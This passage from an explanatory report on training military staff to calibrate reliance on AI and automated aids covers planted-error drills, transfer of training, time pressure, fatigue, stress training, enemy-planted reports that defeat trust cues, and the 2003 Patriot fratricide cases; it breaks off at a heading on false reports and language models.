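The most direct remedy is to plant errors, because a reliable tool makes few of its own. A headquarters could insert a false answer among every 50 or so genuine ones and reveal it once the officer has accepted or rejected it. With a model that errs once in 200 answers, she would learn of a mistake about every 50 answers, whether or not she had checked that one, instead of every 1,000. The evidence for this comes from laboratory results, chiefly the drop from 20% to 5% after one early failure. The flight simulation suggests varying the rate of planted errors from week to week, because people paid less attention to automation that always behaved the same way.

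Planting errors would add considerable risk and work. Over 1,000 answers, the officer would face 20 planted errors and only five real ones, and someone would have to recall every planted error she missed before it reached an order. If the planted errors looked different from the model's real mistakes, she would learn the wrong trust cues, so they should come from errors the model has made. Checking also takes time. If the planted errors led her to check two answers in five instead of one in five, she would make 200 extra checks per 1,000 answers. At two minutes each, that is 400 minutes' work to catch one more real error, which is easier to justify for fuel tables and orders than for routine correspondence. Planting errors in copies of finished products would be safer than planting them in live ones, but she would know that she was taking a test.

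Scored spot checks avoid putting false information into circulation. A supervisor rechecks a random sample of the answers that an officer has handled and tells her what she missed. But if the model errs only once in 200 answers, a monthly sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, so a clean score is weak evidence that she is vigilant. Scoring whether she opened the source is easier, but it would also reward people who look without taking anything in. The supervisor could instead ask what the source said, as the researchers did when they stopped the simulation. Of the 77 students who had caught the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

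Software could also show officers their own habits, such as how often they accept an answer without opening its source. The nearest test is in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), in which 704 people practiced fractions with a language model or, in a control group, without AI. Some of those with the model saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skill. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. Points for using less help had no detectable effect. The participants were learning a school subject, and the study did not focus on errors in the model's answers, so the result is more relevant to maintaining subject skill than to catching errors.

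Regular work by hand serves the same purpose more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots periodically fly by hand, after evidence that their manual flying skills were declining. The officer could draw up one movement table in ten herself before looking at the model's version, which would exercise her skill and check the model's answer. Drawing up a table would take far longer than reading a finished one, so a headquarters would probably have to do most of this in quieter periods.

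## Whether training on one task carries over to another

The planning officer learned to check a model's arithmetic in movement tables, but in her new post she uses the model for intelligence summaries. Even if she remembers the course perfectly and still checks as often as she should, she may not realize that the course applies, or may not know what to look for in a text with few numbers.

Psychologists speak of near transfer when a new task closely resembles the training and of far transfer when it does not.

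### What makes a task near or far

After a century of research, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attributed the disagreement to comparisons of unlike things. They proposed nine dimensions for describing how far a skill transfers. Three concern the content, including whether the person learned a fixed procedure or a general principle and must remember to use it without a prompt. The other six concern the context, such as the subject, place, delay and purpose.

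Suppose the officer practiced in a classroom by checking a model's summary of a doctrine manual against the manual itself. The table compares that exercise with two later tasks. The second is a course-of-action comparison, in which staff judge rival plans by criteria such as speed and risk.

| Dimension | Live intelligence summary | Course-of-action comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Comparing a text with its sources, as in class | Judging whether the model weighed the plans fairly, which no source can settle |
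| Subject | Reports on the enemy instead of doctrine | Terrain, supply, timing and risk together |
| Setting | A headquarters, with colleagues waiting | A planning group that argues over the result |
| Time | A few weeks after the course | Perhaps a year after the course |
| Purpose | Informing a commander instead of passing a course | Choosing which plan to carry out |

The intelligence summary is near in content but somewhat far in setting and purpose. The course-of-action comparison is far on every row. Barnett and Ceci concluded that no single number can describe far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but many of the most important conditions had not been tested. A claim that a course "transfers" therefore means little unless it specifies what changed between the course and the test.

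Transfer to the tasks least like the training task is also the hardest to study. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested reliance measures on classification tasks, where each answer is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it. A comparison of plans can be partly right, and an officer may keep part of it and rewrite the rest.

According to *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, students often don't realize that something they learned applies in a new context. Others realize it but struggle to use what they learned. More practice at the original task would not obviously help the first group.

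### Two functions of one aid

Training on one function of an aid can fail to carry over even to another function of the same aid, as Bahner and colleagues found with the simulated life-support system. The 2006 experiment had exposed people to failures of the aid's diagnosis function. This one exposed people to misses, in which the aid's alarm function failed to signal a fault.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. In a first four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they trained with the aid after being warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had detected faults, so that nobody overlooked the misses. For the others,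 the aid detected all ten. Every diagnosis it gave during training was correct.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Measure | Had experienced misses | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
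| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing misses made people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed. The students who had only heard a warning caught up after that one real miss. But experiencing misses had no measurable effect on how people checked diagnoses, which is the reverse of the 2006 result.

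The experiment had too few students to rule out a small spillover. The comparison on the false diagnosis is also weaker than it looks, because by then the warned group had met two misses during the test, so it effectively compared students who had met two misses with students who had met four. The data on verifying diagnoses don't have this problem, since they come from the first nine faults. The two experiments are more convincing together than either would be alone, because they used opposite kinds of failure and each produced an effect only where the failure had occurred.

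The effect was this narrow even though the two functions had much in common. They belonged to one aid on one screen, and the operator verified both by clicking on the same readings. By Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this was very near transfer, on the same day and in the same setting. A language model has many more functions. An officer who has practiced on false figures has learned to doubt what the model writes. But if she asks it to list the conflicts in a plan and it lists only three of the four, her training may not prompt her to look for the missing one.

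Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover each function of an aid and the ways it can fail. They also saw a good side to the result. The diagnoses had been correct throughout training, so the students had no evidence against them, and people need to tell a weak function from a sound one before they can trust each appropriately. They cite an earlier study by Muir and Moray in which distrust did spread between separate functions, so trainers can't count on distrust staying with the function that failed, either.

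### General training, specific subject

No staff college can train officers on every task they will give a model, so a general course is attractive. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested a general course in a related skill, judging how far to trust one's own estimates. When a well-calibrated person gives ranges that she is 80% sure of, 80% of them contain the true answer. This skill matters for reliance on a model because an officer who overrates her own estimate will overrule good advice.

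The participants were 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school. They first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Then 25 of them received a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. Finally, everyone answered 20 more general questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

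In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the true answer rose from 42% to about 60% on general questions. On petroleum questions it was 50%, so 8 of the 18 points gained carried over when measured against the group's own starting point. But the untrained group did just as well on the petroleum questions, so transfer was about zero by the first section's formula, which compares the two groups.

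The researchers concluded only that any transfer was incomplete. Their study was an undergraduate project with a small sample, and 72% of the untrained students had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained ones. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the training material into the untrained group.

Still, the remedy in both subjects was to give a wider range, and the questions had the same format. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that people didn't recognize that advice about trivia applied to their own field. Specialists may be especially likely to miss this if they think about their specialty differently from everything else. That would be a problem for a course that trains intelligence officers on general examples.

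Older studies point to partial transfer. A 1961 study found that calibration training improved performance on an untrained task, but by less than on the trained ones. A 1980 study found improvement on similar tasks but none on dissimilar ones. Sellier and colleagues' study of business students is more hopeful. Playing a detective game seems to have improved the students' decisions on a racing problem, though nobody had told them the two were related.

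### When a belief carries over instead of a skill

Transfer can mean that a skill carries over to a new task, which is the purpose of the course. For example, the officer learned to open the source of a claim when working with movement tables, so she does the same with an intelligence summary. Transfer can also mean that a belief about the model's accuracy carries over, and that belief may be false for the new task.

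Distrust of the model can look like better checking in test scores. If officers trained on movement tables catch more bad advice on intelligence summaries than untrained officers do, better checking may have carried over. But if they also reject more of the model's correct answers, they probably just distrust it more.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to another. They recruited 240 American adults online, and each worked with what appeared to be one AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the task order. Participants estimated the chance that the assistant would be right,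 chose whether to answer themselves or let it answer, saw the correct answer, and revised their estimate.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. When a person's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, requires.

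Suppose a model is right on 90% of doctrine summaries and 60% of movement tables. Officers who come to the tables believing it is right 60% of the time start with an accurate estimate. Another officer comes from the summaries, where she correctly believed it was right 90% of the time. Her belief is 30 points higher, but only 9 to 13 points of that difference carry over, so she starts on the tables with an estimate of roughly 70%. She then handles ten tables and learns that six were right. If her starting belief counts for as much as ten observed answers, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of (10 × 0.7 + 6) ÷ 20, or 65%. She moves only half that far and ends at about 67%.

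The effect on behavior would be moderate. In the experiment, when a participant's belief was 10 points higher, the odds of delegating to the AI were about a fifth higher, which would raise an even chance to 55%. But participants saw the correct answer every time. An officer who seldom learns whether a table was right has much less evidence for correcting her beliefs.

Some of this apparent carryover may reflect general optimism about AI, which would lead people to give high estimates on every task without one estimate causing the next. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the 3 to 4 points shrank to 0.4, which was not significant. That is a demanding test, because each participant moved between tasks only twice. The assistant's actual accuracy gives clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the tasks. Coming from a task where the assistant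 was 90% accurate, rather than 30%, raised the next starting estimate by about 5 points. Beliefs seem to carry over, but perhaps by less than the headline figure suggests.

It is also debatable whether people are wrong to carry expectations over from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, but the three accuracies in their experiment were unrelated by design, which participants couldn't know. With a real model, good work on one task is some evidence of general quality, and a person who has seen nothing else has reason to use it. This may be why the result differs from that of the life-support study, where the students had watched both functions at work before the test and could judge each on its record.

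### Guessing at abilities nobody has tested

When people haven't seen a system do a task, their trust in it depends on which other tasks they think the new one resembles. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car, each succeeding or failing at two tasks, and asked how far they trusted each system with other tasks. On a seven-point scale, trust in the household robot differed by 0.28 points between the task they had watched and another of the same type, but by 1.78 points for a different type. One participant trusted the robot to pick up a can of chips because the can was shaped like a bottle it had already handled.

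The difficulty of the maneuver also mattered. People who had seen the car manage a hard maneuver largely trusted it with easier ones, while success at an easy maneuver did little for their trust in harder ones. This is a sensible way to judge a human driver, but AI can solve very complex problems and then fail at seemingly trivial ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, call judging AI this way performance anthropomorphism. An officer who reasons like this will see a model produce an excellent campaign analysis and assume that it can also copy a grid reference correctly.

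*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people using a model's right and wrong answers to predict where else it would succeed. The predictions followed consistent patterns that the models' performance did not match. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Models have improved greatly since then, which may have reduced the mismatch or only shifted it to other questions. Experience with a tool doesn't necessarily correct people's expectations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

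However, surprising errors don't always change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were in simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids (23 cents against 25).

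### Making transfer more likely

Including failures of every function that officers will use has the most direct support, because both life-support experiments found benefits only for the functions that had failed during training. For a language model, this might mean exercises with a false figure, a missing conflict, an invented source and a lopsided comparison. However, the evidence comes from an aid with two functions, and nobody can list all the functions of a general-purpose model, so a course would have to choose the ones that matter most.

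Varied practice is the next best supported, though not by studies of AI. The Learning Scientists' *Promoting Far Transfer in Medical Education* describes an experiment in which students learned from examples set in either one organ system or two. Practice with two was particularly important for the far-transfer cases. Scores were highest when students practiced with two organ systems and also mixed different kinds of examples instead of finishing one kind before starting the next, but the added benefit of mixing was not significant on the far-transfer cases. This suggests having the officer practice the same check on both a movement table and an intelligence report, even if she then gets fewer examples of each.

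Stating the principle and prompting people to use it addresses their failure to notice that it applies. Research on analogies, which Babadimas and colleagues review, found that hints help people apply a known solution to a new problem, and that several examples help them see what the problems have in common. The reviewers suggest telling trainees to apply calibration training to their own field, but did not test the idea. A headquarters could put such a prompt in the template for an intelligence summary, where the officer would see it when she needed it. The prompt would take little effort to add and could plausibly help, given how often people fail to recognize that old learning applies, but its effect on reliance is unknown.

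Practice tests, which slow forgetting, may also help people carry what they learn over to new tasks. Most of the research has used the same material in practice and in the final test, according to *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, though a small but growing number of studies show a benefit on new material.

An officer with better checking skills still won't know how accurate a model is on a task she has never given it, so false starting beliefs need a different remedy. Biswas and colleagues propose warm-up examples and accuracy figures for each task. Before her first live intelligence summary, the officer could judge ten old summaries with known errors and see how accurate the model had been. Ten cases would reveal little about rare errors. If she revises her beliefs as slowly as the people in the experiment, they would also only partly correct a false starting belief.

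## Time pressure, fatigue and combat stress

An officer may remember her training, check out of habit and see that the training applies to her task, yet still accept a wrong figure when she is tired and rushed. People commonly expect strain to increase reliance on automation, and the evidence supports this fairly well for time pressure, but an experiment on tired people found the opposite. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) gives the usual reasoning behind the expectation. Deciding whether to rely on a tool takes mental effort, and people under heavy stress have less of it to spare, so they go by intuition and may rely on the tool when they shouldn't.

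### Tired people who checked more

In 2011, the three researchers who had shown that one early failure makes students more careful published an experiment on sleep loss. Thirty-two engineering students worked on the simulated life-support system in two sessions a week apart, one starting at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. For half of the students, the automated aid only diagnosed faults, while for the others it also carried out the repairs once they agreed. The researchers warned everyone to check the diagnoses. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, late in the second session. Sixteen students had done the night session first, so they met the error by day, and the other 16 met it at night.

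At night, students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds by day. One of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with seven of 16 by day. Those seven had checked less and less as the session went on, while all the night students kept checking. The level of automation did not affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Because the groups were so small, the true gap between night and day could be much narrower, though it probably isn't reversed.

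The researchers explain this with compensatory control theory, which holds that people under strain work harder to protect their most important task and let less important ones slip. The sleepy students did rate their effort higher. They also became slower at a side task, clicking on an icon to confirm a communication link, as the night went on. When students whose aid had carried out the repairs had to manage faults by hand again at the end, they had considerably more trouble at night than by day. An officer who behaved the same way might check the fuel figure properly at 4 a.m. but be slow to answer a radio call, or struggle if the model went offline.

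Results from one night in a laboratory may not hold over weeks in the field. The students knew they could go to bed at eight, so they could make an extra effort, which someone who has slept badly for three weeks may be unable to do. Their impairment was also mild. They felt much sleepier, but reacted only about 5% more slowly on a standard test. The researchers suspect that the students checked diagnoses partly to stay awake, in which case the effect may depend on having little else to do. Verifying a diagnosis took a few mouse-clicks, whereas verifying a sentence in an intelligence summary can mean reading several pages. Earlier studies had found that sleep-deprived operators gathered less information, which is why the researchers had thought complacency might increase.

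The students also protected their accuracy by taking longer over each diagnosis, which someone with a deadline may not be able to do.

### Hurried people who followed the aid

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* that people searching for targets in a drone simulation depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe a related experiment in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

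*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how time pressure affects people's response to bad advice. In the second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a point in the accuracy score. Some people saw the AI's advice at once, and others only after giving their own answer. Half of the participants worked with a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per case.

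| Help given | Followed wrong or second-best advice, without and with timer | Seconds per case, without and with timer | Accuracy score, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | 41%, 59% | 76, 41 | 77%, 74% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 36%, 44% | 79, 55 | 79%, 76% |
| No AI | | 86, 44 | 66%, 51% |

Time pressure made people who saw the AI's advice first follow much more of its bad advice, but their accuracy barely fell. Without AI, time pressure reduced accuracy by 15 points. A hurried officer may therefore be right to rely on a decent tool more than she would if she had time, at least where a single error would do little harm.

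People who work quickly under time pressure can also keep doing so after the pressure ends. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they stayed fast without it, which may explain why overreliance did not rise significantly. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports a similar result with 72 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. An officer who learns to accept the model's drafts during a crisis may therefore keep accepting them after it ends.

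The effect of time pressure depends on which step it shortens. In work by Cao and others, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time for that last step. Pressure can also keep people from using a tool at all. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly students, to assign missiles to missions within five minutes. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left, and the odds of using the automated planner were twice as high as in the other. Yet several participants said afterwards that they should have used it and had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant who did best in the hurried scenario accepted the computer's plan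 and then changed a pair of assignments.

There is less evidence from soldiers. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide on simulated drone attacks in either 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI advice. They report that neither time pressure nor AI advice affected how often people attacked. Participants felt somewhat less responsible when they had AI advice, and also when they had less time. The analysis doesn't cover how often they followed wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether time pressure made them rely too much on the AI. Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

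### Language models against the clock

Staff work with a language model takes minutes rather than seconds. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven partly conflicting documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a company's offer to clean it up. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the whole time, only the first third, only the final third, or not at all. Essays gained points for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources, and lost points for errors.

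People given 10 minutes scored 3.80 if they had the chatbot only at the start, 2.75 if they never had it, and 1.86 if they had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, early users instead scored lower (4.51) than people who never had the chatbot or had it only at the end (both about 5.8). This reversal was statistically significant overall, but many of the differences between individual groups were not, including the one between early users and people without the chatbot at either time limit. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people without it, and were worse at judging which ones to trust (34% of ratings correct, against 44%).

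These results are only indirect evidence about checking, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misreported a document, so participants had few false statements to catch. The experiment suggests that hurried staff gain from a model's first draft, but that people who start with one learn less about the sources they would need to check it. The direct evidence that hurry makes people accept wrong advice still comes from studies of simpler aids. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies, found that few measured what people did after the AI had erred, and called for tests under realistic stress.

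### A lost skill or too little time

An officer who misses an error under a deadline may have forgotten how to check, or she may remember but lack the time. Testing her on similar cases with and without a deadline can show which is true. Suppose untrained people catch 40% of bad advice without a deadline and 30% with one, while trained people catch 70% and 45%. By the first section's formula, transfer to hurried work is (45 − 30) ÷ (70 − 40), or half. If the officer still catches 70% without a deadline, she has kept the skill but lacks the time to use it.

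A simple time budget shows when a trained check can't be completed. Suppose a movement order contains 20 figures. Getting a draft from the model, reading it, correcting it and sending it takes 12 minutes, and comparing one figure with its source takes two:

time needed = 12 + (20 × 2) = 52 minutes

The table assumes that one figure is wrong, that she picks figures at random and that she recognizes the error if she checks it.

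| Time until the deadline | Time left for checking | Figures she can check | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 48 minutes | All 20 | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 | 45% |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 | 5% |

If fatigue makes her take 16% longer over each check, as the sleepy students did, she can still just fit a full check into the hour, but with a 30-minute deadline she gets through seven figures instead of nine.

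A shorter check can't cover everything, so it has to concentrate on the errors that would do the most harm. Before opening the draft, she could spend a minute roughly estimating the fuel: 40 trucks driving 150 kilometers at half a liter per kilometer need about 3,000 liters. She would then notice if the draft listed 30,000, but would probably accept 3,400. She could spend another two minutes comparing the location of the refueling point with its source, then send the order with a note that nobody has checked the other figures. This three-minute check would fit even the 15-minute deadline.

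Making the estimate is a small version of answering before seeing the AI's advice, which was associated with less overreliance in the timed alien task and added 14 seconds per case. Results from people who had the chatbot only for the last third of their 10 minutes suggest that drafting the whole order herself first would be a mistake with so little time. The number of errors the three-minute check would catch in practice is unknown. A headquarters would need to choose the critical figures in advance so that an officer with 15 minutes left doesn't have to spend any of them deciding which figures matter.

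### Practicing under stress

Some people have the skill and time to act but still don't, like the missile planners who didn't think of using the automated planner. Stress-exposure training addresses this problem. Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* describes three phases. Trainees first learn how stress will affect them, including that it will narrow their attention and make them search for less information. They then learn the skills they need, and finally practice them while the instructor gradually adds pressures such as noise or deadlines. Driskell and Johnston cite research in which ordinary classroom practice often failed to improve performance under stress. They also note that stress training works only if trainees experience success, so a drill that no one can finish in time may do harm.

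Nobody can rehearse every kind of stress that combat will bring, so it matters whether the benefit of stress training carries over to new situations. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, trained people for one stressor and one laboratory task, and the benefits remained when they tested them with a new stressor or a new task. This is more encouraging than the life-support experiments on transfer, where exposure to one kind of failure did not improve checking for another. Stress training may transfer better because keeping one's attention on the task is useful almost anywhere, whereas a tool's weak spot is specific to that tool.

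McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested stress training outside the laboratory. They taught 30 people from two US military schools, none of whom had flown before, to follow headings in a flight simulator. Half of them learned to breathe normally, ignore distractions and concentrate on the flight instructions, and practiced with one foot in ice water. All 30 then flew a light aircraft with an instructor beside them. Those with stress training flew more smoothly, and instructors who didn't know who had received it rated them higher. They felt just as stressed as the others, so the training seems to have helped them work under stress without making them calmer. McClernon and colleagues cite an earlier review that found significant improvement in 67% of 37 studies of such training.

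None of these experiments involved advice from an AI, and a first flying lesson is far less frightening than artillery fire. The real flight also came only minutes after the training, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasts for months. A staff course could still easily use the method. The officer would learn the three-minute check in a quiet room, then repeat it with shorter deadlines, more interruptions and a planted error in some of the drafts. Because habits formed under time pressure tend to persist, the course should also include sessions with enough time for a full check.

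## New conditions and enemy deception in wartime

In exercises, officers learn to associate certain signs, or trust cues, with correct or incorrect AI answers. These correlations may not hold in a war, even if the model stays the same, so a rested officer with plenty of time can carry out a trained check perfectly and still accept a false answer.

A cue that staff have learned to trust can fail in two ways. First, conditions can change until the cue carries little information. For instance, agreement between reports is weaker evidence when units under fire are repeating what they heard from each other. Second, an enemy can work out which cue staff trust and attach it to false information, so that information with the cue is more likely to be false.

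### What agreement is worth when an enemy can fake it

Suppose the officer uses a model to read a pile of reports and answer questions about the enemy. In exercises, the reports agree on 40 questions out of 100, and the model answers those correctly 95% of the time. Where the reports disagree, it is right 70% of the time. She sensibly learns to check the model's answers only when the reports disagree.

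Now suppose an enemy plants false reports that agree with each other on 10 of every 100 questions, chosen at random, and the model repeats the falsehood each time. On the other 90 questions, the reports still agree 36 times, and the model gets about 34 of those right. The officer therefore sees agreement 46 times, and the answer is right in 34 of them, or 74%. If p is the share of questions on which the enemy plants reports, then:

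share of agreed answers that are right = 0.95 × 0.4 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.4 × (1 − p) + p)

| Questions with planted reports | Answers right when reports agree | Answers right when reports disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% |
| 5% | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 12.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 58% | 70% |
| 40% | 36% | 70% |

Even a small share of planted reports makes agreement a much less reliable cue, because planted reports always agree, while honest ones agree less than half the time. When 12.5% of reports are planted, agreement no longer helps the officer decide which answers to check. Above that share, agreed answers are more likely to be wrong than the others, so she would do better to check them first. Drift is less likely to reverse the cue, because nothing steers the errors toward the answers she trusts.

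A real enemy would also concentrate its deception on the few questions that matter most, such as where its reserve is, rather than choosing questions at random. The model's average accuracy could then stay high even though its most important answer was false. The officer would be slow to notice because she has stopped checking the agreed answers.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A well-documented case of cues failing under new conditions comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though it involved no enemy deception. Patriot is a US Army air-defense system whose computer classifies objects on radar and guides missiles against them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's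 apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, argued against relying on it in 1992 and later worked on the Army's study of what caused the 2003 shootdowns.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw an object on its screen heading straight for the battery, marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

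The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes a British board of inquiry's findings. The battery's computer used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF query. Its crew also couldn't see the wider air picture because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

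The board also blamed training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practiced recognizing generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board said the crew had about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds.

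After this accident, some units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

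Two batteries reported the missile to their command center. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators for US Central Command concluded that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Matching reports are also the cue in the worked example, and here the cue failed without enemy deception. If interference between radars caused the false track, the second report added little evidence, because the same interference could have produced both reports.

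Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself in automatic mode. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot.

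The volume of friendly air traffic, which had nothing to do with the software, made mistaken Patriot shootdowns much more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,500 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 US engagements. At the same error rate per sortie, an exercise with nine missiles and nine friendly flights would produce a mistaken shootdown about once in 2,300 runs, so crews could train for a whole career without seeing one.

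### System faults and reliance faults

Much of the fault for the two shootdowns lay in design, training and command, though they are often cited as examples of people trusting a machine too much. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) separates two causes. The first is undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people without asking whether people can do it. The second is automation misuse, the crews' unwarranted reliance on the resulting system. Hawley's team warned against putting too much of the blame on the crews, who had done what they had been taught in training and by their commanders.

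The Tornado shootdown was mostly a system fault. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists both shootdowns as cases of automation bias. But its definition requires that the operator could have consulted evidence against the machine, and it excludes people whose workload makes checking unreasonable. The Patriot crew had no IFF response from the jet, no wider air picture and at most a minute to decide. Its best option was to wait, which its training discouraged. Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). A crew with perfectly calibrated reliance might have hesitated long enough to save the aircraft, but only if it had known that the computer could confuse a descending jet with a missile.

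Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, so the Army could have warned crews, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operator training. Reliance training therefore failed by teaching crews the cue but not its known exceptions.

Reliance played a larger part in the F/A-18 case, because several people took agreement as proof and one misjudged what his order would do. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered hindsight bias. *Machine Failing* goes further, arguing that even operators with more experience would have had too little time and information to reduce the risk much. It recommends involving operators in software development before the design becomes too expensive to change.

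That is a good argument for better software, but training is still useful. The Patriot crews still had a decision to make, and they needed to know when to doubt what they saw. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

### False reports and language models

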